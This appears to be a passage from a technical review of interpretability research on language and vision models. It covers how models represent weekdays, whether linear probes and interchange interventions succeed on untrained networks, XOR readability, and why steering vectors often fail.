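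They tested time more directly with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock hours. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart on the ring, so if position on the ring also reflected the time of day, moving from noon to midnight should have turned the activation by half that angle, or 22 to 30 degrees. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, and phrases with no reference to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8 per cent) lay outside the weekday plane.

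They then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering up to halfway towards the next or previous day along the ring changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Steps of the same length along a separate "late minus early" direction moved it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays.

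Sentences that leave the day uncertain do not produce activations in the gaps between the spokes either. In sentences such as "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed close to the spoke for one of the two named days and moved towards the centre.

### One circle or seven directions

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days are seven discrete states. They don't claim that these are seven one-dimensional features, though that would be a tempting conclusion. What follows is inference from their results and others.

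Several findings favour seven separate directions. Each day has its own ray, the distance from the centre seems to reflect confidence, and little lies between the rays. A circle can also form when every word has only one direction. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, using a setup that gave each word one direction. The twelve month directions still formed a circle, because months close together in the year tend to appear in the same passages. The raw word lists also gave a circle without any network.

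The indices of Engels and colleagues cannot settle whether the days form seven isolated points or a continuous ring. Strictly speaking, seven isolated points are a mixture, because a straight line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the cases. On the softened index M, seven equally common points on a circle score 0.29 and a perfect continuous ring scores about 0.22. Both are well below the 0.4 that most GPT-2 clusters exceed, so either could rank near the top.

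Another finding fits badly with the idea that the model adds up seven features, one for each day. Adding Monday and Wednesday at half strength each would give a vector in Tuesday's direction, but the activations for sentences that name both days stayed near Monday or Wednesday. However, the model might have settled on one of the two days by the end of the sentence, where Gupta and colleagues measured the activations.

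A better test would be whether later layers use dimensions outside the plane. The seven day averages in Gupta and colleagues' experiments span six dimensions, as seven points in general position do, and the circle takes up only two. In six dimensions, a linear function can equal 1 for Monday and 0 for every other day, which is impossible in the plane. If later layers use the other four dimensions to tell the days apart, the model could control each day separately, and seven one-dimensional features would be a fair description. If they use only the plane, no edit can raise Monday's score without changing the balance among the other days. The edits by Engels and colleagues favour the second possibility, since the plane was nearly sufficient when they set everything else to its average.

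The answer also depends on which feature the claim is about. "It is Monday" has a direction on either account, but "which day it is" needs at least two dimensions to preserve the circular order of the week.

### Curves that would break the subspace version

Curvature alone does not refute the claim that concepts occupy linear subspaces. Any seven points fit into six dimensions, so the claim can be tested on weekdays only if it specifies fewer than six. A claim that specifies a number of dimensions can be refuted by a concept with many values that needs a new dimension for every few of them. To test this, a researcher could fit a subspace to the activations for half the numbers below 100 and check whether it also captures the other half. Numbers seem to pass, since Kantamneni and Tegmark report that numbers left out of the fit also lay on the helix fitted to the rest.

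A subspace that rotated with the context would be more damaging to the linear claim, because no fixed plane could then hold the weekdays. Gupta and colleagues also tested this, using tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday and replacing that last word with each of the other six days. The text before the weekday mostly moved all seven days together and left their arrangement intact. Activations for the same day were spread over 0.65 ring radii, but only 0.23 after the researchers subtracted each excerpt's average over its seven versions. We would expect this if the model adds a weekday vector to a context vector, and it is good evidence for the subspace version of the claim at that token.

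Linear probes could also fail on a curve that stays in a low-dimensional subspace. On a flat spiral, the inner turns lie inside the outer ones, so no straight line can separate a point on an inner turn from all the rest. The number helix, which Lee and colleagues list as a spiral, does not have this problem. It includes a circle with a period of 100, on which each number from 0 to 99 has its own point, so a linear probe can separate any one of them from the others. A flat spiral would also break Olah's scaling rule if lengthening the vector turned one value into another. The weekday circle seems to fit that rule, since Mistral's answers depended mainly on the angle.

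The remaining test is whether an edit can change the day without changing anything else. If moving from Monday to Friday in the plane changed the day in one text and the subject in another, the effect would depend on the rest of the activation, and the plane would not be a separate part of the representation. Engels and colleagues' main edits cannot test for this dependence because they replaced the rest of the activation with an average.

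## Tests that untrained networks also pass

The experiments on weekdays, Othello boards and facts all used trained networks. A successful probe or edit is evidence that a network has learned a code only if the same test would probably fail on a network that had not learned one. But linear probes can succeed on networks with random weights, and so can interchange interventions when researchers do not restrict the map that selects what to swap.

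### Random labels and random weights

Because a probe learns from labelled examples, it may recover a property from surface patterns or by memorising its training set, even if the model's activations do not encode the property (*Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024). In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, such as class 3 for "table" and class 7 for "run", and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Testing on new sentences does not rule out memorisation, because the same words occur in them. If the probe does about as well on random labels as on real ones, such as parts of speech, its success on the real ones is weak evidence that the model encodes them.

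A control task tests the probe. Researchers can test what training contributed by randomising the network's weights while keeping the same probe and labels, as Li and colleagues did with their nonlinear Othello probes. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that linear probes need this control too.

### Why random features can be enough

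Suppose a network with random weights computes d features of an image x. Each feature might be the cosine of a random weighted sum of the pixels. A researcher wants to recover a quantity z(x), such as the horizontal position of an object. For a large class of smooth quantities, z is an average over all possible random features, each multiplied by a suitable coefficient:

z(x) = E[ β(ω) ψ(ω, x) ]

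Here ω stands for the random weights behind a feature, ψ(ω, x) is the feature's value, and β(ω) is its coefficient. The network has only d of these features, but the researcher can average over them:

ẑ(x) = (1/d) [ β(ω₁) ψ(ω₁, x) + … + β(ω_d) ψ(ω_d, x) ]

This estimate of z is a weighted sum of the network's features, so it is a linear probe. Adding features improves the estimate, just as a larger sample improves an opinion poll. The expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where d is the number of features, K is the largest size a feature can have, and R measures how complicated z is. Doubling d halves this bound, so a linear probe can recover z to any desired accuracy if the random network is wide enough.

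The width required depends on R. The position of an object is a fairly simple function of an image, but whether a sentence is true is an extremely complicated function of its words. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a random language model of realistic size would pass a linear probe for truth.

### Three further tests

Kutluozen and colleagues want to distinguish a network whose activations mostly vary with the probed quantities from one that merely allows a probe to read them. They call the former a linear world model:

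f(x) = W z(x) + μ + ε(x)

Here f(x) is the activation, z(x) lists the quantities, μ is a constant, and ε(x) is everything else in the activation. ε must be uncorrelated with z and have little variance compared with W z.

Their main test reverses the probe by predicting the activation from the quantities. The forward fit is the share of the quantities' variance that an ordinary linear probe explains, and the reverse fit is the share of the activation's variance that the quantities explain. For example, take two factors with variance 1, each with its own coordinate, next to 100 other coordinates with variance 0.2 that are uncorrelated with the factors. A linear probe reads both factors perfectly, so the forward fit is 1. The reverse fit is

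2 / (2 + 100 × 0.2) = 2/22 ≈ 0.09

In a simulation, they drew pairs of numbers from a square, passed them through 256 fixed random cosines, and fed the result to a small network. With random weights, the forward fit was already close to 1 at a width of about 100. At a width of 1,024, it was close to 1 for every network, but the reverse fit differed:

| Network | Forward fit | Reverse fit |
|---|---|---|
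| Trained to report the two numbers, with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trained to report the two numbers, without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |

Weight decay penalises large weights during training, and reading a quantity from a low-variance direction takes large weights. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore suggest that weight decay pushes the network to store the two numbers along its highest-variance directions.

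Another test, spectral concentration, measures whether the leading principal components are linear functions of the factors, using as many components as there are factors. A third checks whether a probe still works under new conditions. In the simulation, this probe was trained on points near the centre of the square and tested on points further out. Both tests distinguished trained networks from random ones at small widths, but less decisively at large widths. At a width of 1,024, random networks scored 0.71 out of 1 for spectral concentration.

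### Pretrained vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested vision models on several kinds of image. Their own benchmark consists of drawn scenes with four people and two animals, whose positions give 12 numbers to recover. The table compares pretrained networks with random copies of the same design:

| Network and images | Forward fit, pretrained | Forward fit, random | Reverse fit, pretrained | Reverse fit, random |
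|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B/16, drawn scenes | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50, drawn scenes | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| DINOv3-B/16, photographs of faces | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| DINOv3-B/16, single 3D shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

On the drawn scenes, the linear probe did slightly better on a ResNet-50 with random weights than on the pretrained one. It did better still when applied directly to the images, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, with a forward fit of 0.995. The positions were already almost linear in the pixels, so a forward fit of 0.93 is no evidence that ResNet-50 learned to represent them linearly.

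The reverse fit gives better evidence of learning on these scenes. All six vision transformers had a higher reverse fit than their random copies, by 0.145 to 0.235. Even so, they were far from linear world models. Twelve factors can explain no more variance than the first 12 principal components, and DINOv3-B/16 reached 31 per cent of that ceiling, against 4 per cent for its random copy. Within the DINOv3 family, the largest model had a higher forward fit than the smallest but a lower reverse fit. Larger models seem to represent the positions more accurately, but the positions account for a smaller share of their activations.

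To test transfer, Kutluozen and colleagues drew the same scenes in two styles, underwater and Wild West, and applied a probe trained on one style to the other. The average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for pretrained DINOv3-B/16 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for a copy with random weights. For CLIP, however, the random copy transferred almost as well as the pretrained model.

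A high reverse fit isn't proof of learning either. In the images of single 3D shapes, factors such as colour and size account for most of the differences between pixels, and this can carry over to a random network's activations. The random network's large lead over the pretrained one also depended on coding hues as points on a circle. When the researchers coded every factor as a plain number, the pretrained network scored slightly higher.

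### What a low reverse fit counts against

A network can fail these tests and still meet all the usual definitions of a linear representation. In the example with 100 extra coordinates, each factor has its own direction, the factors combine by addition, and a linear probe reads them without error. The reverse fit is only 0.09 because the activation also contains a lot of other variation. We should expect the same result if a researcher tests two features in a language model that represents thousands.

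Dividing by the ceiling only partly corrects for this. In the example, the two factors are the two strongest directions, so the ceiling is also 2/22 and the corrected score is 1. If the other variation instead lay in four coordinates with variance 5 each, the reverse fit would still be 2/22, but the ceiling would be 10/22. The corrected score would then fall to 1/5, even though the factors would be just as linear. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their variance-based measures give too little weight to features on weak or superposed directions, and that a feature laid out along a curve also scores low.

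A low score therefore refutes the claim that a chosen set of factors dominates the representation, but not the claim that those factors have directions. All this evidence comes from vision models, although Kutluozen and colleagues say the tests would apply unchanged to language models once researchers specify the factors.

### Linear probes for meaningless combinations

In language models, linear probes can succeed on features the model would not be expected to need. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), Marks reported in 2024 that models commonly have directions for the XOR of two features, which is true when exactly one of the two is true. In one experiment, LLaMA-2-13B processed statements about cities, some of them negated, with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front. A linear probe classified almost perfectly whether exactly one of "the speaker is Alice" and "the statement is negated" was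 true.

This is surprising because XOR has the same form as disc colour in Othello, which a linear probe could not work out from "mine" and the player's turn. If two features simply add, no linear probe can read their XOR. But let a and b be 0 or 1, and let h(a, b) be the average activation for each combination. Suppose that turning on a alone adds a vector u, turning on b alone adds v, and turning on both also adds a small extra vector δ:

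h(1,1) = h(0,0) + u + v + δ

If δ is not a linear combination of u and v, there is a probe w with w · u = 1, w · v = 1 and w · δ = −2. Relative to the score for h(0,0), the probe's score is then 0 when neither feature is present, 1 when only one is, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are. A linear probe can therefore read XOR whenever δ, the departure from addition, points outside the span of u and v and is large enough to stand out from the noise.

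A successful linear probe for XOR is therefore evidence against the claim that these two features combine purely by addition, which is one of the two properties in Olah's revised definition. The representation can still be described as a sum, but only if "both a and b" is counted as a third feature with δ as its direction.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for δ. The network may compute features slightly differently when others are present, for instance because the same attention heads help carry both. It may also need some other combination, such as "first name Michael and last name Jordan", from which XOR follows as a + b − 2 × (a and b). *Compressed Computation* supports this explanation with a toy network in which the neurons that compute ANDs of the inputs also make XOR linearly readable. A more speculative idea is that early layers compute many combinations in case later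 layers need them. Chance seems less likely, because Marks repeated the experiment with the model's weights shuffled and concluded that random high-dimensional structure did not explain the result.

Models cannot make every XOR of a large set of independent features linearly readable. Forster's theorem implies that linear probes can read all the XORs of n such features, including XORs of three or more, only if the space has at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions can therefore be enough for at most 24 features. Some networks do not make even pairwise XORs linearly readable, as the failed linear probes for disc colour show.

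XOR directions can also stop a probe from generalising. If b is false throughout the training data, a and "a XOR b" have the same labels, so a probe could learn either one. When b is true, they have opposite labels. In practice many probes do generalise to new data, and *Compressed Computation* suggests a reason. In its toy model, reading XOR takes coefficients as large as 13.3, while reading the plain feature takes none above 4. Standard training penalises large weights, so it tends to produce a probe that reads the plain feature.

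### Maps that do the network's work

Interchange interventions seem safer than probes because they change the network's output. But the rotation that selects what to swap builds in the assumption that the network stores the variable in a linear subspace. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this assumption. They replaced the rotation R with an arbitrary invertible function φ:

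h(new) = φ⁻¹[ (I − Π) φ(h(base)) + Π φ(h(source)) ]

"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" proves that, under fairly mild conditions, for any network and any algorithm for its task, there is a map φ from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables that makes the two match whenever values from one input are swapped into a run on another. The conditions are that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs never produce the same activation, that every layer has activations leading to each possible output, that the network has somewhat more room than the algorithm needs, and that the network gives the right answers.

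Suppose a network adds two numbers, a and b, and someone proposes that it first computes v = 2a and then outputs v − a + b. This formula gives the right sums, but it also implies that inserting v from a problem with a = 5 into 3 + 4 should give the strange answer 10 − 3 + 4 = 11.

A suitable φ can make the intervention succeed perfectly even if the network never doubles anything. Each problem produces a unique activation, so φ can work like a lookup table that identifies the problem from the activation, writes v in one coordinate, and stores the rest of the information in the others. After the swap, the coordinates hold v = 10 together with "3 + 4". No ordinary problem produces this combination, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused activation that makes the network output 11.

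The same problem arises whenever success under interventions is the only evidence. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between an algorithm and a network under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

### Perfect scores on random language models

A proof that φ exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained such maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They tested this algorithm on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

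The interventions with a nonlinear map gave the predicted answer 100 per cent of the time in language models with random weights. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network can do the task. The map itself must have learned much of the task.

Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

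The linear result is some evidence for a linear code because the untrained network failed that test. Sutter and colleagues say they intuitively favor this reading but cannot justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so even linear maps may have learned part of the task.

In a smaller experiment by Sutter and colleagues, a three-layer network had to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Linear maps worked well in the early layers but much worse in the third, while nonlinear maps worked in all three. However, sufficiently flexible maps also scored over 80 per cent on a random network, so success with such a map is weak evidence that the network stores the equalities at all, let alone in a nonlinear form.

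Using the same text as the base and the source rules out the random networks. The formula then returns the original activation whatever φ is, so the network gives its ordinary answer, which is wrong for a random language model. This check doesn't rule out the doubling algorithm, because that network adds correctly.

### Predicting new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They even grant that the network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets a researcher control the network's behaviour. But they deny that every implementation *explains* the network. A good explanation should predict what happens on inputs that were not used to find the map. If a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by judging sameness, the same algorithm should also work on pairs of arrows, whereas a lookup table for shapes and faces gives no prediction for arrows.

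Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. Their maps worked on new sentences containing names seen in training, but scored low on sentences with unseen names. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. Their argument that the maps were strikingly hard to learn is weaker, because this was true of only one of the three algorithms in the equality task, the one in which the network was supposed to copy its first input.

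The choice of inputs matters even when the map is simple. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model whose two inputs are always equal but whose output depends on only one of them. An explanation in which the output depends on the other input passes every intervention test on these data, but fails when the inputs differ. One reply suggests that such an explanation should include the condition under which it holds, here that the inputs are equal.

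Generalisation is therefore a useful test, but it doesn't favour linear maps by definition. Geiger and colleagues expect researchers will also have to deal with more complex shapes that models form naturally. A nonlinear map that worked on new names but failed on random networks would be good evidence for a nonlinear code.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting φ to linear maps removes the lookup tables but not every false positive. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical English language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female. Nothing in the model uses this neuron. Another direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

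Suppose an activation's first coordinate is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and its second makes the verb singular when negative and plural when positive. "The man next to the counter" is then (−3, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" is (3, −1). Replacing the part of the man's activation that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the woman's adds (3, 3) and gives (0, 2), so the verb changes from "is" to "are". The subject's gender seems to control the number of the verb, although the model contains no such rule. The diagonal parts differ only because the first coordinates differ, but swapping them also changes the second coordinate, which sets the verb.

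Sutter and colleagues also used linear maps to find such features in pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. In the example, swapping the gender coordinate alone would expose the problem, because that swap has no effect on the verb. A high score for a learned linear map is therefore weaker evidence for a linear feature unless the researcher also checks that the part carrying the information produces the effect.

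### What a nonlinear rival has to pay

If a test would succeed whether or not a network has a linear code, its success is not evidence either way. When a linear probe also succeeds on a random network, its success on a trained network is weaker evidence for linearity, because a learned linear code is not needed to explain it. A random network that passes a nonlinear interchange test weakens the evidence against linearity for the same reason. Neither result refutes the hypothesis, since the trained network may still have a linear code.

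Comparing a linear map with a nonlinear one by accuracy alone is also unfair, because the more flexible map can always do at least as well on the data it was fitted to. Sutter and colleagues (2025) note that researchers studying probes struggled with this problem for years without settling it. Proposed solutions included control tasks, plotting a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and description length, which Voita and Titov used in 2020.

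Description length puts accuracy and complexity on one scale by counting the bits needed to write down the probe and then correct its mistakes. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 yes-or-no labels, half of them yes. Writing them out takes 1,000 bits. The probes below are invented for illustration:

| Method | Bits to describe it | Errors | Bits to correct them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 1,000 |
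| Flexible nonlinear probe | 900 | 0% | 0 | 900 |
| Linear probe | 200 | 3% | 194 | 394 |
| Nonlinear probe with a short formula | 250 | 0% | 0 | 250 |

The flexible probe makes no mistakes but scores worse than the linear one, because most of its success comes from its own complexity. The short formula scores best, so this method doesn't always favor the linear hypothesis, although the totals depend on how one encodes a probe.

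A rival explanation must also be specific enough to fail. The scale-based code in small recurrent networks was specific enough, because the edit based on it worked much less often in networks of the same size that used a linear code. A sufficiently flexible nonlinear map would probably have worked in both kinds of network, so it could not have shown that they store the list differently.

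## Steering vectors that fail

If a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations, adding that direction should change how the model expresses the concept. A steering vector that has no effect, or the opposite of the intended one, could therefore be evidence against linearity, but it could also mean that the researcher estimated the direction badly or chose the wrong layer or strength.

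### Building a vector from contrasts

In a widely used method, contrastive activation addition, the researcher collects questions with two possible answers, one of which shows a certain behaviour. For impatience, a question might offer (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now. The model processes each question twice, once followed by "(A" and once by "(B", and the researcher records the activation at the answer letter in one layer. The steering vector is the average difference:

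s = (1/N) Σ [ h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ]

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour, and yᵢ⁻ is the other answer. Subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what they share, such as the topic of the question. Averaging the differences then keeps what they have in common. To steer the model as it answers new questions, the researcher replaces the activation h in that layer with h + λs, where λ sets the strength.

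### A third of inputs move the wrong way

The method's first results, on seven behaviours including sycophancy, were encouraging. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Tan and colleagues then tested it more widely in 2024, on Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat, and found that steering made the intended answer less likely on a substantial share of inputs. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other.

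The same work, a master's thesis, examines these failures in Llama 2-7B-Chat for 36 behaviours. Each vector was built from 250 questions and added at layer 13. On 500 new questions per behaviour, steering usually made the intended answer more likely relative to the other answer, but it made it less likely on about a third of them. That share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours. A vector that only favoured the letter B would also fail on 50 per cent of questions, because it would help whenever B was the intended answer and hurt whenever A was. Tan and colleagues traced part of the unreliability to such preferences for particular answer words.

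In the thesis, steering worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. A typical difference was about twice as long as their average, s, for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behaviour have the same length, their average cosine with s is one divided by this ratio, so about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least. The thesis concludes that a single direction approximates the unreliable behaviours poorly.

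Low agreement can also occur when a behaviour has a perfectly consistent direction. Suppose every difference contains the same behaviour vector b, plus a vector t for the change of answer letter. The difference is b + t when B is the intended answer and b − t when A is. If the two cases are equally common, t cancels and the average is exactly b. But if t is at right angles to b, each difference has a cosine with b of only 0.24 when t is four times as long as b, and 0.5 when it is 1.7 times as long. The behaviours that resist steering may therefore have a behaviour vector that is short compared with the effect of changing the letter. Adding a short vector would have a small effect, which other influences could easily reverse.

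Another experiment in the thesis supports this doubt. Some vectors came from prompts that told the model to show or avoid the behaviour, with no answer letter at the end. The differences between paired prompts agreed so well that ten pairs usually gave nearly the same vector as the full data. But these vectors did not steer clearly better, and for each of the seven kinds of prompt, between 29 and 43 per cent of inputs moved the wrong way. Agreement helps predict which behaviours one method can steer, but increasing it by changing the prompts did not make steering reliable. The thesis notes that its evidence is correlational.

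### The model may lack the concept

Adding a vector for "translate into Spanish" cannot make a model produce a Spanish word it doesn't know. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied such vectors, called function vectors, for 12 tasks in six models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each is the average activation after 15 correct demonstrations of a task, minus the average after 15 incorrect ones. Adding one can make the model do the task without demonstrations.

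Steering succeeded mostly on tasks the model was already fairly good at without steering (the correlation was between 0.73 and 0.87). When steered to name the category a word belongs to, the base version of Gemma-2-9B was right 90 per cent of the time, while the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was right 9 per cent of the time. A researcher can check whether a model lacks the necessary knowledge by asking for the task in plain words or giving examples. If the model still fails, its failure under steering is not evidence for or against linearity.

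*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* attributes the most common type of failure to missing knowledge. In this study, each vector pushes the model towards one answer word. It is the average activation for prompts with that answer minus the average for prompts with other answers. A clustering algorithm sorted the failures in three families of prompts:

| Type of failure | Share of failures | What distinguishes the activations |
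|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | They lie on the negative side of the steering vector |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | Nothing |
| Chaotic | 10–27% | They are unusual, and small random changes have large effects |
| Low engagement | about 10% | They barely respond to changes and lie close to neutral |

The study interprets the "wrong direction" failures as prompts where the model does not encode the concept. But the main experiments steer prompts whose correct answer is some other word, and these would tend to lie on the negative side even if the model encoded everything correctly. In the "indistinguishable" cases, the wanted word often ranked second to fifth, so stronger steering might have worked.

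### The vector may be a poor estimate

A shortage of examples is probably not the main reason these steering vectors fail. In the thesis, the vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs for most behaviours, and the steering experiments used 250 pairs.

More data doesn't help if the examples differ in the wrong respect. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 when they came from different kinds of prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports that function vectors for one concept are nearly orthogonal when they come from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Changes of wording seem to matter less. In Nadaf's experiments, antonym vectors in Llama-3.1-8B had 74 per cent accuracy on both the original templates and differently worded ones.

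Researchers can identify a bad estimate by searching for a better vector at the same layer, for instance by using gradient descent to find one that produces the desired answers on training inputs. If this vector works on new inputs, the original average was a bad estimate. Trying several methods also helps. *SteeringControl* (2025) compared five methods in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour. Poor combinations also caused severe changes in other behaviours.

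### The layer may be wrong

A steering vector can fail because it was added at the wrong layer, in which case the same procedure works at another layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, a vector meant to replace London with Paris in Gemma-2-2B had no effect on the completion of "Big Ben is located in" when it was added at layer 13. When it was added at layer 22, the model continued with "the heart of Paris, France". Since the thesis used layer 13 of Llama 2 for all 36 behaviours, some of its failures could be due to the choice of layer.

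The study on Gemma proposes using the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to earlier layers, to predict where steering will work. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers, such as Europe and Asia, the correlation between the lens's best accuracy and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts for which both values are near zero. Among the 12 concepts in Gemma-2-2B with a lens accuracy above 10 per cent, the correlation was 0.52.

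Nadaf found that function vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, while the logit lens showed correct answers only in layers 28 to 32, the reverse of what this method predicts. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering passed a 10 per cent threshold although the lens stayed below it at every layer. The two studies' results probably differ because the vectors represent different things. A vector for "Paris" only has to reach the output intact, so adding it at a late layer works well, but a vector for "name the capital" has to be added before the layers that look up capitals. The logit lens therefore can't replace testing the layers by steering at each one.

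A conference abstract for *Steerable but Not Decodable* adds that a small nonlinear network could read the answer in 5 of 10 such cases. This doesn't show that the model encodes the answer nonlinearly, because a linear probe trained at that layer might also have read it.

### The push may go too far

Adding a large vector can move an activation so far from those seen in training that later layers no longer process it sensibly, and steering may then fail. Showing that no text could produce the steered activation is not enough to explain the failure, because the same is true for almost any added vector, including those that steer successfully. There are only countably many possible texts, so the activations they produce occupy zero volume in the continuous activation space.

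Varying the strength can answer this. For a small enough push, the score of the intended answer relative to the other changes by

change ≈ λ g · s

where g is the gradient of that score difference at the input's activation. An excessive push should help at low strengths and fail at higher ones, often with garbled text. If the answer moves the wrong way even at tiny strengths, then g · s is negative and the size of the push isn't to blame. The thesis reports its reversals at λ = 1, so they could be of either kind.

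Adding a steering vector also changes both the angle and the length of an activation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* argues that steering methods differ mainly in how they combine these changes. A researcher can isolate the change in angle by rescaling the steered activation to its original length. If the garbled text disappears, the extra length caused it.

### There may be no shared direction

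If the concept has no single direction, a steering vector trained for one input should work on that input, but no vector should work across inputs at any layer or strength. This must be tested on new inputs, where even the best vector should fail. Training inputs aren't enough because, with 500 of them and 4,096 dimensions, some vector almost always has a positive dot product with all 500 gradients, so it would move every training input slightly the right way.

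Even if steering fails, the model could still store the concept along a fixed direction but respond to it differently depending on the context. Impatience, for example, has to raise the score of answer A in some questions and answer B in others. Probes that work across contexts would favour this explanation over a nonlinear code.

### The cylindrical hypothesis

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that steering can be unreliable even if every concept has a direction. They keep fixed directions but allow them to overlap, which they must once there are more concepts than dimensions. The difference between two activations is then a weighted sum of concept directions:

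v = r_c − r = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …

Let r be the activation for one input and r_c an activation that leads to a fluent answer expressing the target concept. The line from r to r_c is the axis of the cylinder. Each concept's contribution may have a component perpendicular to this axis, but these components must cancel because the contributions sum to v, which lies along the axis.

A steering vector averaged over other inputs will usually not align with this axis. Gao and colleagues summarise its component perpendicular to the axis using a plane. In some sectors of the plane, this component strengthens the target concept, while in others it strengthens competing concepts and delays or blocks the target. A researcher who knows v can calculate how far a steering vector departs from the axis, but cannot determine from v which sectors help, because many combinations of concepts add up to the same v.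 The hypothesis therefore predicts that steering will show regular trends on average but be unpredictable for individual inputs.

Gao and colleagues tested this on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. When they shrank the sideways part of the steering vector, the target concept appeared only at higher strengths and the text stayed coherent for longer, as predicted. However, shrinking this part also shortens the whole vector, and a shorter vector would have both effects at the same λ. Comparing vectors of equal length would separate the two explanations.

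They also predicted that steerability should depend on the angle θ between the steering vector and the axis, in proportion to sinᵐθ cosⁿθ. The correlation with this formula had a single clear peak, but they chose the exponents m and n by searching for the best fit. In another test, inputs with similar axes did not need similar steering strengths (the correlation was −0.034). Unpredictable sectors would explain this, but so would noise in measuring the strength each input needed.

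To examine the cylinder directly, the researchers trained vectors of 20 different lengths for each input. They used the main direction of these vectors as the axis and the next two directions as the plane, then measured how the loss for a target sentence varied around the axis. The low-loss and high-loss sectors stayed at roughly the same angles along the axis. In Gemma, the average loss varied by 0.51 around the circle and by 6.05 along the axis, compared with 0.07 and 1.59 for randomly chosen directions.

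These sectors should appear in any smooth network. For small steps, the change in loss is the dot product of the step with the gradient, so half of any circle lowers the loss and the opposite half raises it. Random planes look flat because they contain little of the gradient. The stable position of the sectors is somewhat more informative, since the gradient could have changed direction along the way.

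The hypothesis's core assumption is hard to refute because, if there are more concept directions than dimensions and they span the space, every vector is a weighted sum of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they offer "a conceptual framework rather than a directly verifiable property". Fixing the directions in advance, or limiting how many can contribute at once, would make the assumption testable. The more specific predictions are already testable, and would be wrong if the sideways part made no difference at equal total length, or if someone could predict the helpful sectors of new inputs from v. If the hypothesis is right, failed steering is evidence against the claim that concepts are orthogonal, but not against the claim that they have directions.

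### 950 concepts and their dictionary entries

Researchers can also check a steering vector with a sparse autoencoder. If a vector for "legal contracts" is the model's own direction for that concept, the autoencoder should break it down into a sum with a prominent term for legal contracts. In *Behavior Is Not Representation* (abstract, ICML 2026), Shukla turned this expectation into a statistical test of the linear representation hypothesis.

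The test covered 950 concepts, four ways of making steering vectors, and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The right dictionary entry was among the top 20 for at most 0.4 per cent of concepts. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer beat chance after correction for the number of tests. Some vectors seemed to match the dictionary, but mostly through entries for formatting and syntax. The vectors that changed behaviour most were made by gradient descent and were nearly orthogonal to the entries for their concepts.

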